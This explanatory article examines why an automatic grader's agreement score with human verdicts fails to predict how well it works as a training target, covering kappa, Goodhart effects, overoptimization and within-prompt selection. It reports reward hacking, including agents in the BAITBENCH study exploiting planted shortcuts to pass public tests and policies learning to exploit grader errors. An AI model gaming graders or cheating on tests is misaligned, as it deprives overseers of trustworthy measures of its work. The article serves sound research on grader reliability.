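# Why a grader's agreement score fails to predict its worth as an optimization target

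## What does a grader's agreement score measure?

An automatic grader is a program that scores an AI model's answers. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) rely on graders because people cannot mark every answer that a model produces during training. A grader can measure a finished model or supply the target that a model is trained to hit. To choose a grader for either job, developers usually take a fixed set of answers, get verdicts on them from people or a stronger grader, and count how often the candidate grader gives the same verdicts. This count, which can be expressed in several forms, is the grader's agreement score.

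### Graders, policies and optimization

Some graders are reward models. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then train a neural network until it tends to give the better answer the higher number. Other graders are LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models with instructions to evaluate. A judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

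r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, s the judge's score on criterion cₖ, and wₖ the weight of that criterion. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for the right drug, three for the right dose and one for plain wording. An answer that names the drug in plain words but gets the dose wrong then earns six points out of nine.

The model that writes the answers is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's rule assigns a probability to each possible answer.

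The simplest way to optimize against a grader is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that the combination is effectively a new policy, because it takes a prompt and returns an answer. The grader has no influence when n = 1, but when n = 1,000 the user may receive a kind of answer that the policy writes only once in a thousand attempts.

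Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model against that reward model. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which limits how far training can move the policy to raise its score. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects or trains for high grades. It is low when the grader picks the best of four answers and high in a long reinforcement learning run.

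Developers turned to this method for goals nobody could write down exactly, such as being helpful in conversation, which is why Lambert calls reward models proxies of the true objective. The choice of proxy affects how well the trained model performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science questions under five different LLM judges, and changing only the judge made the trained models' scores vary substantially. Developers therefore need some basis for choosing a grader, and they usually use the agreement score.

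### Four ways to count agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, illustrate it with two obstetricians who each classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They call the same six abnormal and the same eleven normal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%.

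Evaluators prefer pairwise accuracy for reward models because the raw scores have no natural scale. They take pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one and count how often the grader gives that answer the higher score. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Only the order matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

Correlation suits answers marked on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the grader's scores rise and fall with the reference scores. Some versions compare only the rankings. A grader that scores every answer two points too high still has a correlation of exactly 1 with the reference, because a constant error doesn't change how the scores vary from answer to answer.

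Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. If 90 of 100 answers deserve a pass, a grader that passes everything agrees with the reference on 90 answers. Its chance agreement is also (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.90, so its kappa is 0. A grader that fails ten answers, five of them correctly, also agrees with the reference on 90 answers (85 passes and five fails). Its chance agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, even though its percent agreement is the same as the first grader's.

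For the obstetricians, chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that kappa can fall close to 0 even at 85% agreement when nearly all the cases are alike. A low kappa may reflect a lopsided set of cases as much as a careless rater, which is one reason to report raw agreement alongside kappa.

These measures dominate the evaluation of LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, compares 13 studies by agreement rate and ten by kappa. The kappas range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, and the study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.80. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses agreement as a qualifying test. A judge must first correlate strongly with the consensus of human scores. To count as human-like, it must then have an average kappa with human annotators within one standard deviation of the annotators' average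 kappa with one another, which was 0.801. The judges that passed had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. On that set of answers, such a judge can serve as one more human annotator.

A judge can have a high agreement score even when its errors run mostly in one direction and fall disproportionately on a few checklist lines. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was known beforehand, then had Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge was wrong on only 4.72% of verdicts, and its totals correlated with the correct totals at 0.921. Nearly all the errors were generous. The judge gave credit for a missing element 10.4% of the time and refused credit for a present one 0.1% of the time. Five of the 130 checklist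 lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes.

### Reliability and validity

Test designers in psychology and education distinguish reliability from validity, which an agreement score tends not to separate. Reliability is the consistency of scores across raters, occasions or test items, while validity is how well scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A program that scores an answer's quality by counting its words is perfectly reliable, because the same answer always gets the same score, but that score may not support any conclusion about quality.

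Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, follow the US professional standards for testing, under which validity depends on how well theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. On this view, the same test may be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Measuring a finished model and guiding a model's training are different uses of a grader, so evidence that supports the first use does not automatically support the second.

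A classical result connects the two properties. Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, give it as the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The true-score correlation is the correlation two measures would have if neither contained random error. Schmidt and Hunter imagine two researchers studying the same two mental abilities, which have a true-score correlation of 0.50. The first uses long, careful tests with reliabilities of 0.90 and finds a correlation of 0.45. The second uses short tests with reliabilities of 0.60 and finds 0.30. The results seem to conflict only because the short tests contain more random error.

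Since no correlation can exceed 1, the formula implies that a score's correlation with a criterion (the outside standard it should track) cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a grader has a reliability of 0.90 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the highest correlation to expect between them is √0.54, or about 0.73. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook on personnel testing, explains that foremen's ratings of their workers are usually unreliable, so an investigator should compare a test's correlation with those ratings against this limit instead of against 1. Likewise, a grader that correlates at only 0.65 with noisy human ratings of AI answers may be close to the best result those ratings permit.

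The limit caps the correlation but doesn't guarantee any minimum. It depends only on how noisy the two measures are. Only the true-score correlation reflects whether they measure the same thing, and it can take any value. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* notes that a test's correlation with a criterion reaches the square root of the test's reliability only when the criterion is identical to the test's true score, and that in practice the correlation is likely to be much lower. The word counter is an extreme example because its reliability is 1. Against human ratings with a reliability of 0.60, its ceiling is √0.60, or about 0.77, but its actual correlation depends on how closely length tracks quality in the answers being graded. The correlation could be high if writers add words only when they have more to explain, and could vanish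 if they pad their answers, even though the program is the same in both cases.

Reliability figures also depend on the answers being graded. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency that rises when answers that satisfy one checklist line tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so it reflected the answer set rather than the judge's accuracy. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in completeness, and the coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68. A study can assess the judge itself by using labels known to be correct, or by varying the judge or its instructions. Even then, an accuracy figure holds only for the kind of answers used to measure it.

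### When two judges agree

Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on small data-modelling tasks. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. Two LLM judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then read the record of each run and decided whether the agent's final solution amounted to cheating.

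The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.872. A third judge, from a model family that had supplied none of the agents, agreed with one of them on 96.4% of runs and with the other on 93.5%. Agreement was lower on the task that required the finest judgment, in which the data were pure noise and an honest agent could only report finding nothing. The judges still agreed on 86.4% of those runs, but kappa dropped to 0.52. One judge found cheating in 11.7% of them and the other in 21.0%, so most of the runs they agreed on were ones both had cleared. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a difference in how much noise the two judges tolerated before calling a result suspicious.

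The researchers also collected 31 labels from people who had not seen the judges' verdicts. With unclear cases excluded, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of them. These figures do not estimate the judges' overall accuracy, because Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, especially runs on which the judges had disagreed. The judges may well do much better over all 1,258 runs. In the five cases where a person contradicted the judges' shared verdict, comparing the judges with each other could not have revealed a problem. If the person was right, both judges made the same error, and their agreement score rose just as it would have if both had been correct.

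### Answers that nobody wrote for the grader

Every agreement score in these examples comes from answers that nobody produced to get a high mark from the grader. Zhu assembled the science answers from prepared sentences. The agents in the cheating study were trying to raise a public test score, and their reward did not depend on the two judges' later verdicts. Using a grader as an optimization target changes the answers, because optimization favours whatever the grader scores highly, including answers it overrates.

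There is some evidence that a score's agreement with human ratings can decline as people optimize for it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and point to the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard ranked entries by an automatic score based on overlap with reference answers and reference sentences. Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, then compared the leaderboard score with the human ratings across a moving 12-month window of submissions. The correlation began moderately positive, declined, and for some ratings turned negative. Ten systems are weak evidence for a trend, and here human developers did the optimizing, one submission at a time. Reinforcement learning optimizes against a grader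 automatically, at every step of a training run. It is therefore unclear how much an agreement score measured before training can tell us about the grader's verdicts on the answers that training will produce.

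## How can two graders with the same agreement score train different models?

Two graders with the same agreement score can't train different models in the idealized case where each grader's scores and the true quality of the answers are jointly normal. Scores and quality then each follow a bell curve, and quality rises with the score along a straight line with bell-shaped noise around it. The correlation ρ describes this whole relationship. Graders with the same agreement score have the same ρ, so selecting answers with either one brings the same gain.

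### When agreement is enough

Take any two answers. The gap between their scores and the gap between their true qualities are also jointly normal with correlation ρ. The grader ranks the pair correctly when the two gaps have the same sign, which happens with probability

pairwise agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 50% therefore means ρ = 0, and agreement of 75% means ρ ≈ 0.71.

The gain from best-of-n sampling follows from the straight line. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in true quality. If the top score among n answers is m standard deviations above average, the expected gain in true quality is ρ × m standard deviations. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) uses the same identity in a proof about repeated choices among random options.

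The expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77, so a perfect grader choosing the best of 16 answers gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality on average. A grader with 75% agreement has ρ = 0.71 and gains 0.71 × 1.77, or about 1.25. It captures 71% of the possible gain however many answers it chooses from, so choosing from more answers always helps. Raising agreement to 80% would raise ρ to 0.81 and the gain to 1.43.

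This arithmetic assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that they have no pattern a policy could learn, and that the policy's answers keep coming from the distribution on which developers measured agreement.

### Errors of different sizes

The first assumption fails whenever a grader's errors cluster at a few widely separated values. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant's survey of open problems about AI agents, gives a simple case in which a measure equals the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds, while the true values vary by only about 1. In half of all pairs, both answers get the same shift, and the measure ranks them correctly. In the other half, the answer shifted up ranks higher, which is correct half the time. Pairwise agreement is therefore 75%, even though the measure's correlation with the true value is only about 0.10.

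A different grader could score 71% of answers exactly and add a huge random number, positive or negative, to the scores of the other 29%. Both scores are exact in half of all pairs (0.71 × 0.71), and the grader orders the remaining pairs correctly half the time, so agreement is again 75%.

| Grader | Pairwise agreement | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
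| Perfect | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Bell-shaped error | 75% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Shift of plus or minus 10 | 75% | 0.55 | 1.40 | 3.04 |
| Huge error on 29% of answers | 75% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true quality. The grader with the shift does well at large n because about half the answers get the +10 shift, and it ranks those perfectly. Its pick from 1,000 answers is therefore the best of about 500. The grader with huge errors does worse as n grows. Among 16 answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one has a huge positive error. When one does, the grader picks the answer with the largest such error, whatever its quality.

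A pairwise accuracy leaderboard would rank the three imperfect graders equally. Pairwise accuracy depends mostly on ordinary answers, because most random pairs contain nothing extreme, whereas the result of best-of-1,000 selection depends almost entirely on the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) generalizes this contrast. Heavy selection does little damage when the difference between measure and goal is normally distributed, but when that difference follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

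### Two graders that are both right 95% of the time

Errors can also have a pattern. Suppose that only 1% of a policy's answers to a hard prompt are good. Each time grader R grades an answer, it has an independent 5% chance of giving the wrong verdict. Grader S makes mistakes only by passing one group of bad answers, which share some surface feature and make up 5% of all answers.

Of 10,000 answers, 100 are good. Grader R passes 95 of them and 495 bad ones, while grader S passes all 100 and 500 bad ones. Each grader makes 500 errors, so both agree with the true labels 95% of the time. Kappa is also similar, at 0.26 for R and 0.27 for S, and about one in six of the answers each grader passes is good.

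Each round of training multiplies the share of every kind of answer by its average reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. Under R, a good answer earns 0.95 on average and a bad one 0.05, so the odds of a good answer grow 19-fold each round. Under S, all good answers earn 1, as do bad answers with the feature, while other bad answers earn 0. The first round therefore removes the bad answers without the feature, and the shares stay the same after that.

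| Round | Good answers under R | Average grade from R | R's agreement | Good answers under S | Average grade from S | S's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 6% | 95% | 1% | 6% | 95% |
| 1 | 16% | 19% | 95% | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| 2 | 78% | 76% | 95% | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 95% | 17% | 100% | 17% |

A developer who watched only the grades would prefer S, which awards full marks after a single round. S has not changed, but its agreement score has fallen from 95% to 17% because training has removed nearly all the answers that it judged correctly.

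Best-of-n sampling would not reveal the difference between the graders. With n = 16, the chance of getting a good answer is about 10% under either grader, and with very large n it levels off at 16% or 17% under both. Training gives different results with the two graders only because it repeats the selection and R makes new errors each time. If R always misjudged the same answers and the policy could learn which ones, training with R would stall just as it does with S.

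Small changes to S have large effects. If S passes the bad answers with the feature only half the time, good answers get twice as much reward on average as those bad answers, and they make up more than 99% of all answers by the tenth round. If S instead passes those bad answers every time but fails 5% of the good ones, its agreement score is still 95% to the nearest percentage point. The share of good answers then rises to 16% in the first round but falls to under 2% by round 50.

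### Random and systematic errors in training

Real training works less neatly than this reweighting, but the underlying rule is similar. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They found that it approximately follows the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which types that do better than average become more common. For pass/fail grading with random errors, the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

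dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. J is the rate at which the grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If J is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long that takes. With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative it gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues observed the same change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python code under artificial noise.

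By this measure, S looks slightly better than R at the start, with a J of 0.95 against 0.90. After one round, S passes every answer the policy still writes, so its J is 0. The equation remains correct at each moment, as Rad and colleagues point out, but J can change as the policy changes. A J measured before training therefore shows the initial direction of learning but may not predict the final result.

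In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums with long decimals, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately introduced specific errors into the grader. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 85.6% accuracy after 500 steps of training against the correct grader. When the grader accepted a random half of all wrong answers, the model reached 82.2%. When it accepted wrong answers within 10% of the correct value, accuracy stopped at 69.2%.

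In other runs, the grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model reached 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another. The first word could appear alongside correct working, while the second came with a way of writing answers that usually produced wrong sums, so training reinforced a bad method. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing a pattern really are.

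They then repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. Rewarding a phrase that initially appeared in 12.8% of answers, with a conditional advantage of −0.13, left the model solving 2% of problems. Rewarding one that initially appeared in 5.9% of answers, with a nearly identical advantage of −0.14, left it solving 89%. The rarer phrase disappeared before training could reinforce it. No one could have predicted these results from the number and harmfulness of the errors without also knowing what the policy already tended to write. The word that ruined the first model did not harm another model that never used it.

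A grader that makes fewer errors can train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct value and restricted it to near misses on one side. The new grader misjudged fewer answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the policy steadily towards answers that are too high or too low, whereas errors on both sides partly cancel.

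Random error can do harm in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of imperfect graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one result from the survey, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without the reversals. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slow learning. In another set-up, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Because training budgets are finite, slower learning can also mean a lower final score.

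The result also holds outside arithmetic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated graders with random errors matched or beat real graders of equal or higher measured accuracy.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and an agreement score can bound at most one of them.

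The regressional effect comes from ordinary noise. Selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. In the joint-normal case with 75% agreement, the best of 16 answers scores 1.77 standard deviations above average but is only 1.25 above average in quality. Agreement determines the size of that gap exactly in this case, but agreement alone doesn't determine it when the errors have some other shape, as the graders with lumpy errors show.

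The extremal effect occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. On ordinary days its readings would closely match those of a better instrument, so comparing the two would not expose the error in storms. A simple curve fitted to a limited range of data can fail in the same way when someone selects for values far outside that range.

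The causal effect arises when a score and a goal are correlated, but the features that raise the score don't bring about the goal. Carrying an umbrella, for example, is correlated with rain but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A policy trained against it can then add words without adding information. An agreement score reflects how length and quality are correlated in existing answers, not how quality changes when a policy makes its answers longer.

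The adversarial effect requires another agent with goals of its own. In the traditional example, colonial officials in India offer a reward for dead cobras, and people start breeding them. Reinforcement learning creates a similar incentive because it rewards the policy for the grade itself. This can matter even if the policy has no hostile intentions. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of possibilities will find some that work against the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because its models were too weak to act strategically, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

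Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rough order in which the effects appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If they are right, a test on answers that nobody has optimized will mostly detect regressional effects. S is partly an exception because its errors are already present in the starting answers, and anyone who read 50 of those errors would notice the feature they share. The agreement score doesn't show this pattern because it only counts errors.

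### What low average error guarantees

A low average error limits how much a grader overestimates the chosen option on average, but this guarantee weakens quickly as selection gets stronger. Demski and Garrabrant consider quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the measure's average error over the whole set is at most c, it overestimates the chosen option by at most c/f on average. In the worst case, all the error is in that top fraction.

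With an average error of 0.05, keeping the top half limits the expected overestimate to 0.1. Keeping the top 6% raises the limit to 0.05/0.06, or 0.83, and S reaches it exactly because five in every six answers it passes are bad. Keeping the top 1% allows an expected overestimate of 5, which is no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. Quantilization reduces the risk by limiting how hard it selects, but it requires someone to supply the trusted set and estimate c.

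Training can concentrate on a single answer, and the limit is then c divided by that answer's original probability. A small enough error would therefore guarantee a good result if no answer were too improbable, but language models don't meet that condition. There are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers even at a length of about 130 tokens (the word fragments that models write in). Some of them must have an original probability below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, and no feasible measurement could push the average error below that.

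Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable one. The version of S that fails 5% of good answers shows that a grader can have low error and still lead to high regret. If its wrongly passed answers shrink from 5% of the total to 0.01%, its agreement score rises to 99.94%. Bad answers with the feature still earn slightly more reward than good ones, so they still come to dominate, about 120 rounds later than before. The change helps if training stops early, but nobody can tell from the agreement score when to stop.

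### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for drift

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does limit how far training can go. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of answer x and P(x) the trained model's. The penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers on which the grader is reliable.

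Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting a policy's drift from the starting model can fail completely if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and assume that true quality is not heavy-tailed. Under these conditions, for any target score and any limit on drift, some policy reaches the score while staying within the limit. As the permitted drift shrinks towards zero, that policy's true quality approaches the starting model's or something lower.

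The proof uses a policy that produces very high-scoring answers more often than the starting model does, though still rarely. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The starting model then scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that does so once in a thousand answers raises the average score by more than 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If scores followed a standard bell curve instead, a 1-point rise would require a divergence of at least 0.5, and relying on rarer extremes would require even more.

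The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Capping the scores removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error when extreme values matter, as very large profits or losses do for a program that trades shares.

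Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and a search for exceptionally high-scoring text found nothing that would give a large gain for little drift. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the failures that other researchers had measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors and quality are not independent.

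That condition is easy to violate. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard bell curve, and the grader is exact except on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of average, where it makes large errors that average to zero. The highest scores then go to middling answers with errors that raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues state that the quality of the selected answers tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the middling range, but the conclusion still holds, because quality would have risen without limit if errors of the same kind had been independent of it.

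S violates it too. A pass/fail grade is bounded and can't have a heavy tail, yet a drift penalty doesn't correct S. Good answers earn the same reward as bad answers with the feature, so the ratio between them stays at one to five however strong the penalty is. The penalty interferes more with R, because reaching 99% good answers under R takes a KL divergence of about 4.5, while reaching the point where S can't improve the model further takes 2.8.

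Using a correct grader for some training steps can fix failures that a penalty can't. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a correct one on every tenth step. In the runs that had levelled off too low, this mostly restored normal learning, though at a slower pace. It barely helped in the runs that had collapsed, and they had to use the correct grader on every second step to prevent the collapse.

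### The same ranking at a different speed

Even perfect agreement does not guarantee useful training. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. A reward model that scores good answers 0.501 and bad ones 0.500 ranks every such pair correctly but gives the policy almost no training signal.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the answers the policy is likely to write. If V is 1,000 times smaller, that minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can succeed if it gives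 a high score to one excellent answer that the policy already writes fairly often, because its mistakes about the other answers then matter little.

These proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The comparison between the two reward models also assumes a simplified policy that adjusts each answer's probability separately. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not fix the problem in general, because a reward model may give widely different scores to answers overall but similar scores to the ones a particular policy writes. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can therefore train one language model quickly and another slowly.

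Some errors are even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that earn a moderate reward. A grader that wrongly scores those answers low steers the policy away from them and can speed up progress. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes, or that the grader scores low, have a negligible effect. An agreement score counts all of these errors against the grader, just as it counts errors that ruin training.

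## What does choosing between answers require that an overall score hides?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both compare answers to the same prompt. An overall correlation with human ratings pools answers to many prompts, so part of it reflects how well the grader distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones. That ability doesn't help with choosing between two answers to one prompt. A grader with a good overall score can therefore be bad at making that choice, even before any policy has started to exploit it.

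*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic graders of English-to-German translation, including two decoys that were not given the translation they were grading. One scored only the English source text and the other only a reference translation, so each gave every translation of a given passage the same score. Over all translations pooled together, the decoys still correlated with human scores at 0.262 and 0.246, ranking 13th and 15th, ahead of BLEU, a long-established metric, at 0.149. When the correlation was computed within each passage and then averaged, both decoys scored zero. Genuine graders also do worse when compared on translations of the same source. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that their correlations with human judgments were only low to fair in this setting.

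### Prompt means and deviations

Any grader's score for answer i to prompt x splits into two parts:

S(x, i) = μ(x) + ε(x, i)

Here μ(x) is the grader's average score over the answers to that prompt, and ε(x, i) is how far answer i's score is above or below that average. Reference scores split in the same way. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes μ but not the order of the answers, so the choice between them depends only on ε.

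Suppose an easy prompt has two answers with reference scores of 0.95 and 0.85, and a hard prompt has two with 0.25 and 0.15. A grader gives the first pair 0.85 and 0.95, and the second pair 0.15 and 0.25. Its overall correlation with the reference is 0.96, yet it scores the worse answer higher both times, so its correlation within each prompt is −1. The overall correlation is high because the grader's average score for each prompt matches the reference average, and the gap between the two prompts is much larger than the gap between answers to the same prompt.

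In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much this matters for an LLM judge, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers, three from one of Meta's Llama models and one from a larger Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

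The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation between the deviations was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. When every prompt has the same number of answers, the two levels combine as

overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within prompts

The second term is about 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 came from agreement about prompts. On these data, a grader that gave all four answers to each prompt that prompt's average reference score would have had an overall correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, but would have chosen between the answers at random.

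### How much of the possible gain the judge recovered

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a grader delivers:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

Each term is an average reference score over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. When the scores are jointly normal and have no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation.

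In Landesberg's example, four answers to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The best choice yields 0.90 and a random choice averages 0.74, so a judge that ties all four recovers none of the difference. A judge that picks the second-best answer does worse than chance, with a recovery of −27%.

Pairwise accuracy can miss whether a judge picks the best answer, even though it compares answers to the same prompt. A judge that ranks the 0.90 answer first and the other three in reverse order gets three of the six pairs right and recovers 100%. A judge that ranks the 0.90 answer last and the other three in the correct order also gets three pairs right, but its recovery is −27%.

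On the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied 16%. When the judge did separate two answers, it ordered them correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that figure to 55.2%.

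A 20-point scale does not have to cause this large a loss. In a simulation by Landesberg with a fixed level of noise, cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The loss more likely came from the judge giving similar answers identical scores even though its scale had room to separate them.

The choice of test answers also affects the result. Each prompt in the data had a fifth answer that was deliberately bad. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, the accuracy on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at separating the four serious answers. A benchmark full of obviously bad answers can therefore overstate how well a grader will choose among similar ones.

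Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help it choose between answers. Landesberg fitted a curve that brought each judge's scores closer to the reference while preserving their order. Across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

The same five judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, show how far the pattern extends.

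| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. Of the two, only the overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. So an overall score may still help distinguish a strong judge from a weak one, but it is a poor guide to how much a judge will improve the answers users receive. Landesberg also sketches a proof that any overall correlation strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

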